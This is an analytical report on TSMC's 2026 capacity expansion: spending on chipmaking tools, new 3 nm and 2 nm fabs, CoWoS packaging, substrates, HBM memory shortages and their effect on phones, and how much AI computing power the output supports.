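SEMI expects worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment to reach $165.9 billion in 2026, about 23% more than in 2025, and $229 billion in 2028, according to TechNews' *SEMI：2030 年全球半導體產值有望達 1.5 兆美元* (2026). That would be average growth of about 17.5% a year from 2026 to 2028.

TSMC's share depends on how much of its capital budget goes to tools. If the share is two thirds, as in the board's May approval, the middle of the 2026 budget range includes about $41 billion for tools, or a quarter of the world total:

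62 × 2/3 ÷ 165.9 ≈ 0.25

TSMC's share falls to 19% if tools make up half of the budget and rises to 28% if they make up three quarters. The estimate also assumes that TSMC pays for tools in the same year that suppliers record the sales, which is only roughly true because of deposits and late payments.

If TSMC's equipment needs for 2026 really came to about $68 billion, they were equal to 41% of worldwide sales.

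The same method gives a rough test of the forecasts for TSMC's spending in 2027. The analysts' average of $75 billion would include about $50 billion for tools, or 26% of a $195 billion market. UBS's forecast of $90 billion would include $60 billion for tools, or 31%. For UBS to be right, TSMC would have to take a clearly larger share of the world's tools while memory makers are also expanding, or toolmakers would have to sell more than SEMI expects. Higher sales are possible, since SEMI made its forecast in July, before ASML's customers raised their estimates again.

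### Why suppliers expand cautiously

A toolmaker has to hire people, order parts and enlarge its factories long before customers pay for the machines. ASML's changing outlook for its 2026 sales shows how hard it was to judge how much to expand. Arkolith's *ASML Raises 2026 Outlook on AI Chip Demand* (2026) gives the January and April ranges for those sales.

| Date | ASML's outlook for its 2026 sales |
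|---|---|
| July 2025 | Could not confirm any growth |
| October 2025 | Not below 2025 |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion |
| April 2026 | €36–40 billion |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion |

ASML's shares fell 11.4% on the day of the July 2025 warning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip gear provider ASML shares drop 11% on cautious 2026 growth outlook* (2025). A supplier that expanded quickly then would have been right, but it would have been betting against its largest customer's industry on very little evidence. Long-range forecasts were also unstable. In July 2026, SEMI expected the chip market to reach $1.5 trillion in 2030, but by the end of August one of its executives expected more than $2 trillion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026).

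Building too much capacity can be expensive. If ASML and its suppliers prepared for 110 EUV machines a year and demand fell back to 65, about 40% of that capacity would stand idle. Zeiss would be especially exposed, because a plant for EUV mirrors has no other obvious use. Changes in trade restrictions could also cut a supplier off from customers after it has expanded.

ASML has less to lose from building too few machines. No other company supplies EUV machines, so when a chipmaker can't get one this year, ASML usually makes the sale later instead of losing it. Tight supply also gives ASML more power over prices. Its gross margin rose from 51.6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57.5% a year later, although its managers had expected it to improve mainly because of newer models, higher volume and upgrades.

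There is little sign that ASML is holding back output to keep prices high. In July it was already preparing for 110 EUV machines in 2028, though it did not have orders for all of them. Its shareholders would also gain if it sold more machines at current margins, as long as demand lasts. Caution in 2025 and long lead times for parts are enough to explain the shortage.

### What TSMC does about it

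TSMC tries to reduce suppliers' risk by sharing its plans early. Huang said in October that TSMC works with toolmakers in advance to prepare capacity, much as TSMC's customers do with it. An early forecast lets a company such as Zeiss start on the slowest parts before TSMC settles the details of its order. But a forecast doesn't commit TSMC to buy, so suppliers still bear much of the risk.

Firm orders shift more of that risk to the chipmaker. By July, ASML had a significant number of EUV orders for 2028, which its managers said had not happened so far ahead in many years. Some customers have also shown interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030. ASML hasn't named them, but TSMC has good reason to be among them because it is building so many fabs.

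TSMC can also produce more with the tools it already owns. It is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and shifting capacity between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. This works because many tools can be used for more than one node, but it reduces capacity at the older node.

Chipmakers can also add capacity by buying ASML's upgrades, which make installed EUV and immersion machines faster. A chipmaker that gets 10% more wafers from each of 100 machines gains as much as it would from ten additional machines, and it needs no new cleanroom. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter, above the €2.9 billion it had forecast in July. According to ASML's managers, chipmakers want the fastest new machines for 2 nm and later nodes, and upgrades mostly for the lines they built earlier.

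The gain from an upgrade depends on the rest of the production line. If the etching tools are already running at full capacity, a faster EUV machine only makes wafers wait longer to be etched.

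## Building about twenty factories at once

TSMC is building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six in other countries, according to 林's report on Cliff Hou's September speech. In the past it could build only four or five at a time.

### What counts as capacity

Capacity is the number of wafers a fab can process in a month at a given node, such as 25,000 at 3 nm. The node matters because wafers at newer nodes go through more steps, so the same tools process fewer of them. Output can be lower than capacity if customers order less or machines break down.

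A fab can make only as many wafers as its scarcest type of tool can process. If it has enough EUV machines for 30,000 wafers a month, enough etching tools for 25,000 and enough inspection tools for 20,000, its capacity is 20,000, and another EUV machine wouldn't raise it. A finished building with no tools has no capacity, even if TSMC has spent billions of dollars on it.

### From an empty site to full output

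TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows how long each stage can take:

- TSMC needs land, permits and connections for electricity and water before it can build. It announced the fab in May 2020 and began construction in April 2021, eleven months later.
- Builders put up the shell and then fit out the cleanroom with filters, pipes, pumps and power lines. The first tools arrived in December 2022, 20 months after construction began.
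- Engineers install the tools and run test wafers until the fab makes working chips reliably, which is called qualification. In Arizona, installation and qualification took about two years, and volume production began in late 2024.
- Output then rises over several quarters as TSMC adds tools and improves the yield.

The stages overlap, because engineers can install tools in one part of a cleanroom while builders finish another. TSMC can also build faster than it did in Arizona, where going from the start of construction to volume production took about three and a half years. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024, though part of the difference is that Kumamoto makes older and simpler chips.

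Qualification is slow partly because a wafer takes more than three months to pass through a 3 nm line. If engineers need one full batch to find problems and a second to check the fixes, the two batches take at least half a year. Engineers can save time by testing groups of steps separately.

TSMC's 2 nm node is a recent example of the last stage. Three quarters after volume production began, it brought in only 8% of wafer revenue.

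A completely new node takes much longer than a new fab for an existing one. According to TSMC, C.C. Wei said in July that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years. A14 is due to enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, a fab makes early wafers before the process is fully proven.

### Counting the fabs

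News reports disagree about how many fabs Wei mentioned on the October earnings call. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) reported nearly 25, while 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) reported nearly 20. Wallstreetcn has nearly 25 in its summary but nearly 20 in its transcript. The lower number is almost certainly right. In that transcript, Wei lists 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, a total of 18 or 19, and Hou had given the same numbers six weeks earlier.

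These fabs are at very different stages. Hou said the 13 in Taiwan were under construction at the same time, but Wei said TSMC would build them "over the next several years". Some may be little more than cleared land, while others are nearly ready for production.

The number also depends on what counts as one fab. TSMC often builds a large site in phases, each with its own building. In February, a press report reposted on SemiWiki described construction of the third and fourth plants at Fab 20 in Hsinchu, which will make chips at nodes beyond 2 nm. The report's count of up to ten fabs in Taiwan included some that TSMC had not yet started work on. If TSMC counts phases too, "13 fabs" doesn't mean 13 separate sites.

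Some of the 13 are packaging plants, but TSMC hasn't said how many. At least part of the packaging expansion is in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, where one plant is already in mass production. TSMC plans two more there in a second phase, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. The local government expects to complete the infrastructure for the whole 90-hectare site by 2031, so TSMC may not need all of it for the current programme.

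Not all of TSMC's fabs abroad serve AI. Its joint venture in Germany will make chips for cars and industrial equipment at older nodes. Dividing the capital budget by the number of factories would give a misleading cost per factory, because they include advanced wafer fabs, packaging plants and at least one fab for older-node chips.

### Four new 3 nm fabs

The plan for 3 nm is the most detailed part of the programme. In July it included one new fab each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October, Wei added a second one in Taiwan because of strong demand. The dates come from Wallstreetcn's transcript:

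| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of volume production | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Building finished, tool installation under way |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 | Newly announced |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | On schedule |

TSMC has brought the Arizona fab forward twice. In January it moved the start of production from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked for chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October it settled on the third quarter of 2027. Since engineers were already installing tools by then, installation and testing will probably take at least nine months after the building is finished.

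Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* also gives the first half of 2028 for the start of production at the additional Tainan fab, only about 15 to 20 months after the announcement. A fab usually takes two to three years, so TSMC had probably started on the site or the building before October, perhaps for another purpose. If it was starting from an empty plot, the date looks too early.

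The Japanese fab will cost about $17 billion, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). That is more than a quarter of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, but TSMC will spread the cost over several years.

TSMC hasn't published the planned capacity of the four fabs. For a rough idea of the scale, suppose each processes 25,000 wafers a month, the size TSMC calls "mega". Together they would add 100,000. The earlier estimate of 3 nm sales in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about 220,000 wafers a month. The new fabs would raise that by about 45%:

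100,000 ÷ 220,000 ≈ 0.45

The full increase wouldn't arrive before 2029, because two of the fabs won't start production until 2028 and will then need time to raise output. Four fabs of this size couldn't support another few years of growth at the recent rate, but they may not have to, since some customers will move to 2 nm.

### Converting 5 nm lines

TSMC can add 3 nm capacity sooner by converting 5 nm lines in Taiwan, because the building, the cleanroom and many of the tools are already there. Engineers add or replace tools where 3 nm requires it, adjust the others and qualify the line for the new process.

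A line converted from 5 nm to 3 nm processes fewer wafers, because 3 nm needs almost twice as many EUV layers. If EUV machines are the bottleneck and TSMC adds none, a line that processed 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm can process only a little more than 10,000 at 3 nm.

At Epoch AI's prices, that conversion would cut monthly revenue from $350 million for 20,000 5 nm wafers to $200 million for 10,000 3 nm wafers. Conversion therefore makes most sense if the 5 nm line would otherwise have spare capacity, or if TSMC can add enough EUV machines to keep output up. Spare 5 nm capacity may become more common as Nvidia moves from Blackwell to Rubin.

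In the third quarter, 3 nm revenue grew and 5 nm revenue slipped, which fits a gradual shift of this kind. The results don't show how many tools TSMC converted, because customers' orders also changed.

TSMC also moves work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines without fully converting them. Even a very advanced chip has some coarse layers, mainly in the upper wiring, that don't need the newest tools. An older line with free time on suitable machines may be able to handle some of those steps.

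### Doubling 2 nm capacity

TSMC expects its annual capacity for 2 nm and closely related processes to more than double in 2027. Fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung are already raising their output, so this increase depends less on new buildings than the 3 nm plan does.

The October forecast is faster than an earlier one. On the July call, an analyst cited a TSMC chart that showed 2 nm capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei replied that the number was now bigger. Growth of 70% a year multiplies capacity by 2.89 over two years. If it doubles in 2027, growth of about 45% in 2028 is enough to reach the same level:

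1.70 × 1.70 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.45

A fab's annual capacity depends on its average monthly capacity over the year. Suppose a fab's capacity rises steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 60,000 at the end, for an average of 40,000. If TSMC adds no more tools and capacity stays at 60,000 throughout 2027, the fab's annual capacity still rises by 50%. Part of the doubling in 2027 could therefore come from tools that TSMC installed in 2026.

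### The older spending behind 2026 revenue

None of the four new 3 nm fabs can contribute to 2026 revenue. In the third quarter, 92% of wafer revenue came from nodes already in volume production by the end of 2022, and the other 8% came from 2 nm fabs that were under construction years before 2026.

TSMC's capital spending was about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, less than half of what it is now. If spending takes two to three years to turn into output, TSMC's 2026 capacity depends largely on what it spent in those two years. Wafers are in short supply partly because TSMC planned those budgets before it knew how much AI demand would grow.

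TSMC's revenue is expected to reach $176 billion in 2026, almost double the 2024 figure of about $90 billion. The company has achieved this growth partly by filling underused lines, selling more expensive wafers and getting more output from existing tools. Once those lines are full, further growth will depend more on new fabs.

Some purchases avoid the long delay. An additional tester in an existing plant may be running within months, and a few new tools can remove a bottleneck in an otherwise complete fab. These purchases cost little compared with new fabs.

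### Construction workers and electricity

TSMC is building so many fabs in Taiwan that it may struggle to find enough construction workers. 凤凰网 reported a shortage but gave no figures, and 林's report on the same speech didn't mention a shortage, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is.

A shortage of workers is plausible because much of the work in a fab requires special skills. Pipes that carry very pure or poisonous gases need careful welding, and electricians have to connect hundreds of large machines without contaminating the cleanroom. A company can't quickly train thousands of people to do this, and several sites may need the same crews in the same month.

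TSMC has been short of skilled workers before. In July 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough of them to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help, and production began in late 2024. Sending them would be harder now because they have more work in Taiwan.

Electricity is another concern, and in January Wei said he worried first about Taiwan's supply, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Fabs run day and night, and even a brief interruption can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. A new fab therefore can't start until it has a reliable grid connection, even if TSMC finishes the building sooner.

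### The extra $100 billion for Arizona

In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already planned to invest in Arizona. The new money is for several wafer fabs at 2 nm and newer nodes, as well as packaging plants. Asked how many, Wei said "probably additional four or more" and confirmed that this included packaging.

That works out at up to $25 billion per plant. The wafer fabs would cost more than the average, because packaging plants need cheaper equipment. The estimate assumes that all the money goes into plants and none into roads, offices or research.

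TSMC's Arizona site employed more than 3,000 people on 1,100 acres when the company announced the $165 billion plan in 2025. TSMC has since bought a second piece of land nearby, with room for several fabs, according to StatementDog's transcript of the January call.

The full $265 billion is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026. Even if TSMC spent a third of a $62 billion budget in Arizona every year, spending the full amount would take about 13 years. Wei said in July that the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

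The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how much TSMC will build in the next few years. The $44 billion in US investments that Taiwan's government had approved by September is a better guide, and it is only a sixth of the announced total. TSMC also has political reasons to announce large sums in the United States, and fabs there cost more to run than in Taiwan.

### Texas

TSMC is also considering a second large American site. In late September and early October, Digitimes (2026) carried reports that the company was weighing a campus with several fabs in Texas, which could cost tens of billions of dollars. On 15 October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was studying places outside Arizona, including Texas, and had sent a team there.

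A new site in Texas could give TSMC more land, electricity and workers than it can get around Phoenix. But TSMC would have to repeat the early stages it has completed in Arizona, and its suppliers would have to set up there too. The first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to production. At that pace, a Texas fab announced at the end of 2026 would start production in the middle of 2031. TSMC's experience in Arizona might save it a year or two, but the fab would still open too late to relieve the current shortage.

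### Terafab

In October, Wei also said that TSMC was discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, with Musk's side. TSMC is considering whether it could use capacity there. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that the project was in Texas and that TSMC was still evaluating a collaboration. Wei was open to different arrangements but insisted that TSMC operate the fab.

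Tesla had already begun preparing to build without TSMC. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that Tesla had approached Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research about tools, and that Musk was aiming to start production around 2029. Samsung, which makes chips for Tesla, suggested instead giving Tesla more capacity at a fab in Taylor, Texas. Intel joined the project in April (TrendForce, 2026).

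The main attraction for TSMC would be a site or building that someone else had paid for. This could shorten the first stages, but the fab would still need tools from the same suppliers and engineers who know TSMC's processes. If Terafab went ahead without TSMC, it would compete with TSMC for those tools and engineers. Tesla has also approached Taiwanese toolmakers and companies that build fabs, and in March TrendForce reported that Terafab was hiring in Taiwan, apparently targeting mainly TSMC's staff.

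Musk would gain even more from a deal. A newcomer can buy a building and tools, but would need years to develop a 2 nm process and reach a good yield. TSMC already has the process and could bring it to the new fab. Wei's condition that TSMC must operate the plant would protect TSMC's knowledge, but leave Musk with much less control than a company usually wants over its own factory.

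## Other limits on the supply of AI chips

TSMC's new 3 nm fabs will raise the output of AI accelerators only if the supply of other parts grows too. An accelerator needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging to join them, and a substrate, which is the board beneath the package. To run, it also needs space in a data centre with enough electricity. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many accelerators can run, and in 2026 that was probably memory.

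### A worked example

Suppose the world's chipmakers can supply the following inputs each month, measured by how many accelerators each is enough to make. TSMC then raises its 3 nm capacity by half, and nothing else changes.

| Input | Enough for, before | Enough for, after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm processor dies | 100 | 150 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 110 | 110 |
| Advanced packaging | 120 | 120 |
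| Substrates | 130 | 130 |
| Finished accelerators | 100 | 110 |

Output rises by only 10%, because the memory runs out after 110 accelerators. TSMC may still sell all of its new capacity, since makers of phone chips and server CPUs also want 3 nm wafers. Its revenue can therefore grow faster than the number of accelerators.

New designs can make the shortage worse. If the next accelerator model has 50% more memory, the same memory supply is enough for only 73 units, fewer than before the expansion, although each is more powerful.

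### How CoWoS works

TSMC's CoWoS packaging (chip on wafer on substrate) has four main steps:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, the thin bases that connect processors and memory. Copper-filled holes carry power and signals through to the bottom. In the original version the interposer is a single piece of silicon. Blackwell's version uses small silicon bridges set in resin.
2. Bonding tools attach the tested dies and memory stacks to the interposers. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
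3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, thins the wafer from below until the copper shows, and saws it into separate modules.
4. Another set of tools joins each module to a substrate, which completes the "on substrate" step. The package then gets a lid and a final test.

A mistake in the second step can ruin good processors and memory that cost far more than the packaging. Such mistakes are rare, as TSMC's CoWoS yield was above 98% by May (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). Better yields can therefore add almost nothing to output, so TSMC needs more packaging lines to increase it.

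### CoWoS capacity in 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. In the table below, the figures for 2023 to 2025 are those Epoch AI uses, and the 2026 range is TrendForce's, as given in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). The last figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which also gives 130,000 for the end of 2026.

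| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Packaging capacity has grown much faster than wafer production capacity, partly because packaging tools arrive sooner. Chen put the lead time for these tools at seven to nine months or more, compared with about a year and a half for a new EUV machine.

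The number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers, because packages are getting larger. In October, C.C. Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to Wallstreetcn. One exposure covers at most 858 square millimetres, and a 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size:

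70,700 ÷ (5 × 858) ≈ 16.5

A wafer has room for five packages with fourteen times the area. The actual numbers are lower because rectangular packages don't fill a round wafer. To keep the cost of large packages down, TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

The evidence on whether packaging is still a bottleneck is mixed. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by year-end. But in July, Wei called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). CoWoS was still in short supply in mid-September, as were 3 nm and 2 nm wafers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

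These reports are compatible. If the gap is a share of demand, customers wanted about 88,000 wafers a month at the start of the year and will want about 144,000 at the end. TSMC is catching up even though demand is growing by roughly 65% over the year, but a tenth of demand is still unmet.

### Packaging work for other companies

TSMC has long outsourced much of the last step, joining the module to the substrate, to specialists such as ASE, Amkor and SPIL, but it kept nearly all of the harder chip-on-wafer step in-house. In August 2026 it decided to give ASE and others much more of the chip-on-wafer work, according to 许's *台积电扩大AI芯片CoW封装外包，产能瓶颈有望缓解*, which cites a Korean newspaper.

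The packaging companies were still negotiating tool orders at the time. Lead times are at least seven months, so most of their new lines can't start before the spring of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and the cloud companies have also been seeking capacity directly from Amkor and UMC. Intel offers a competing packaging method called EMIB.

### Substrates

The contacts on an interposer are far too small and close together for an ordinary circuit board. A substrate spreads them out through many layers of copper wiring, separated by an insulating film called ABF. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto developed this film and makes nearly all of it. The substrate's stiff core contains glass cloth, and another Japanese company, Nittobo, is the main supplier of the best grades.

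Chien Shan-chieh, chairman of the large Taiwanese substrate maker Unimicron, took part in the same September discussion as Cliff Hou and said the imbalance between supply and demand had worsened, according to Wallstreetcn. He said the industry relied heavily on small and medium-sized Japanese suppliers for ABF materials and for the technology to make holes through glass, which future substrates may need. Unimicron had held more than ten in-depth meetings with customers and these suppliers in 18 months.

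Substrates are also getting harder to make. Silicon expands very little when heated, so a large substrate that expands more can bend and crack its joints with the chip. Customers want materials that expand less, and insulation that lets signals travel faster. A substrate for a larger package, with twice the area and 50% more layers, uses three times as much film, so film supply would have to triple to make the same number of accelerators.

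Substrate buyers are already signing multi-year contracts, according to Borecraft's blog post *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026). In August, a Wallstreetcn headline cited a TSMC packaging expert nicknamed "Mr CoWoS" as expecting that only memory might be scarcer than ABF substrates over the next few years. But there is little public evidence that substrate shortages have already limited the supply of accelerators.

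### Why AI takes so much memory

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies piled on a base die that controls them, with thousands of vertical connections through the pile. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Demand has grown because customers are buying more accelerators and each one carries more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB and its B300 has 288 GB, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra to have 1 TB per processor, about three and a half times as much as the B300.

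HBM also takes up more of a memory fab than the number of gigabytes suggests. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide, estimates that it needs about twice the wafer area of ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data, and that only 50–60% of it works. Together these figures mean that each gigabyte of HBM displaces three to four gigabytes of ordinary memory:

2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.3

2 ÷ 0.5 = 4

The guide is a weak source and the yield may have improved, but memory makers would lose a lot of ordinary DRAM even at a much better yield.

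Memory is the most expensive part of an AI accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% and that of processor dies stayed at 13–14%. The dies and packaging, which are TSMC's part of the work, therefore make up less than a third of component costs.

All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. Prices of other memory have also risen sharply. WSTS, the industry's statistics body, forecast in June that memory sales would rise by 250% in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Global semiconductor market to hit US$1.5 trillion in 2026*). Memory makers can't produce three and a half times as much in a year, so most of that increase must come from higher prices.

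### How expensive memory affects phones

According to the market research firm IDC, AI orders and long-term supply agreements take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the type of memory used for storage. In its December forecast, described by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, IDC expects phone shipments to fall by a quarter, from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. It expects the average price of a phone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

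IDC has changed its mind a lot during the year:

| IDC forecast (2026) | Phone shipments in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| February | −12.9% | +1.9% |
| August | −16.7% | About −3% |
| December | −14% | −12.6% |

The February figures come from IDC (2026), and the August figure for 2026 comes from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The −3% follows from IDC's statement that it has cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones since August. IDC now expects a smaller fall in 2026 than it did in the summer, but a much longer slump.

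Counterpoint Research expects smartphone shipments to be 81% of their 2025 level in 2027 and 86% in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's forecast for 2027 is lower, at 75% of the 2025 level.

Phones under $200 account for all of the decline. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million of them in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 and below its earlier 2027 forecast of 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That is a drop of 353 million from 2025, while the whole market shrinks by about 314 million. Shipments of phones that cost $200 or more would therefore rise by nearly 40 million, partly because higher prices push some models above the $200 line.

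This protects TSMC, which earns most from the advanced processors in expensive phones. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide phone shipments fell by a record 22% from a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). TSMC's smartphone revenue stayed about the same in US dollars, so it earned about 27% more per phone shipped. Some of the increase came from Apple's move to 2 nm, and some from chips for phones that reached shops after September.

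TSMC could lose phone business in 2027, and in October Wei said the company was planning cautiously for that year, partly because of rising component prices. But smartphones bring in about a fifth of TSMC's revenue, so a 10% fall in phone sales would reduce its total revenue by about 2%. TSMC could also offer any wafers this freed up to AI customers, who would then need even more memory.

PC shipments face a similar decline, to 227 million in 2027, which would be the lowest since 2005. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, because new memory capacity will go to AI and other servers first.

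### How much computing power TSMC's output supports

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, measured by how many simple 8-bit calculations it can do per second. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates. The amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that rate had always applied, 60% of the total would have come in 2025:

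20 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5) = 12 million in 2025

12 × 2.5 = 30 million in 2026

TSMC's packaging capacity leads to a similar estimate. It averages about 100,000 wafers a month between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, or 1.2 million a year. If each wafer yields ten usable packages, that is enough for 12 million accelerators. Google's accelerators, called TPUs, give a rough idea of their computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 12 million accelerators also come to 30 million H100-equivalents.

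The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and the figure of ten packages per wafer is an assumption. The sales total also includes Huawei's accelerators, which TSMC doesn't package. Still, both methods suggest that the industry will add more computing power in 2026 than in all previous years combined.

Epoch AI found some signs that growth is slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

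Better designs get more useful work out of the same number of calculations. Running a model depends heavily on memory speed and the links between chips, so Epoch AI has an index that includes both. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by that measure, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

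### Power for data centres

A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the rating of its accelerators, because servers, networks and cooling need electricity too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If 12 million new accelerators are rated at 1,000 watts each, about the same as a Blackwell B200, they need around 24 gigawatts:

12 million × 1,000 W × 2 = 24 GW

New York City uses about 5 gigawatts of power, based on a comparison in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

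A power shortage affects TSMC later than a memory shortage does, because a cloud company can receive and pay for accelerators before it has the electricity to run them. If unused accelerators pile up in storage, the company will order fewer, and TSMC will notice only when the smaller orders arrive. This is one reason TSMC has sent its own staff to check on American data centres.

By Epoch AI's figures, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that installation takes one quarter. It didn't count idle chips, so the gap isn't evidence that chips are already going unused.

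Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage. Rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were rising in 2026, according to user nl's SemiWiki forum post in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Customers were evidently short of accelerators that were already running, which could result from too few new chips or too little power to run them.

### Which input is scarcest

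Epoch AI wrote in May that packaging limited the supply of accelerators from late 2024 to early 2025, and that memory then became the bottleneck and would remain so through 2027. TechSoda also concluded in July that the limit had moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But AsiaAI.FYI expected packaging to remain a significant bottleneck through at least 2028, and Borecraft saw the limits spreading to substrates, materials and power.

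Memory makers are sold out, and customers are offering to pay for their factories. This is much stronger evidence of a bottleneck than the common argument based on how much of the supply a few companies use. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. But hardly anyone else buys CoWoS or HBM, so these four companies would use most of the supply even if there were plenty.

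The 12% shows that AI companies had room to outbid phone and PC makers for wafers in 2025. They have less room now, since AI chips already account for nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output. Epoch AI expected advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other new accelerators moved to 3 nm.

Packaging is the input most likely to become easier to get in 2027. If the reported plans are right, CoWoS capacity will grow by about half, and ASE and others will add more. TSMC's new 3 nm fabs will add little that year. HBM supply can grow faster than total memory supply only if memory makers shift more capacity away from phones and PCs, as IDC's forecasts imply they will. Memory is therefore the most likely bottleneck in 2027, with 3 nm wafers close behind.

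The component that limits supply can also differ between customers. Amazon buys its HBM directly from the memory makers, according to SemiAnalysis. A company that secures enough memory this way may instead have to wait for 3 nm wafers.

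## What the expansion does to TSMC's margins and prices

TSMC's gross margin was about 67% in the first three quarters of 2026, up from 59.9% in 2025, even though the company was spending more than ever on fabs and tools. Most of that spending hadn't yet counted as a cost. It will reduce profit from 2027 onwards, as the new fabs start production.

### From payment to depreciation

When TSMC pays for a tool, the cost reduces its profit only later, through depreciation. According to its 2025 accounts, TSMC depreciates machinery over five years and buildings over 10 to 20, in equal yearly amounts, starting when each asset is ready for use. An EUV machine that TSMC pays for in 2026 and starts using in January 2028 therefore doesn't affect profit in 2026 or 2027. Its depreciation adds to costs from 2028 to 2032 and then stops, even if the machine is still making chips.

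The same arithmetic works for a whole year's budget. If three quarters of $62 billion, the middle of the 2026 range, goes to tools, their depreciation comes to:

62 × 0.75 ÷ 5 = $9.3 billion a year

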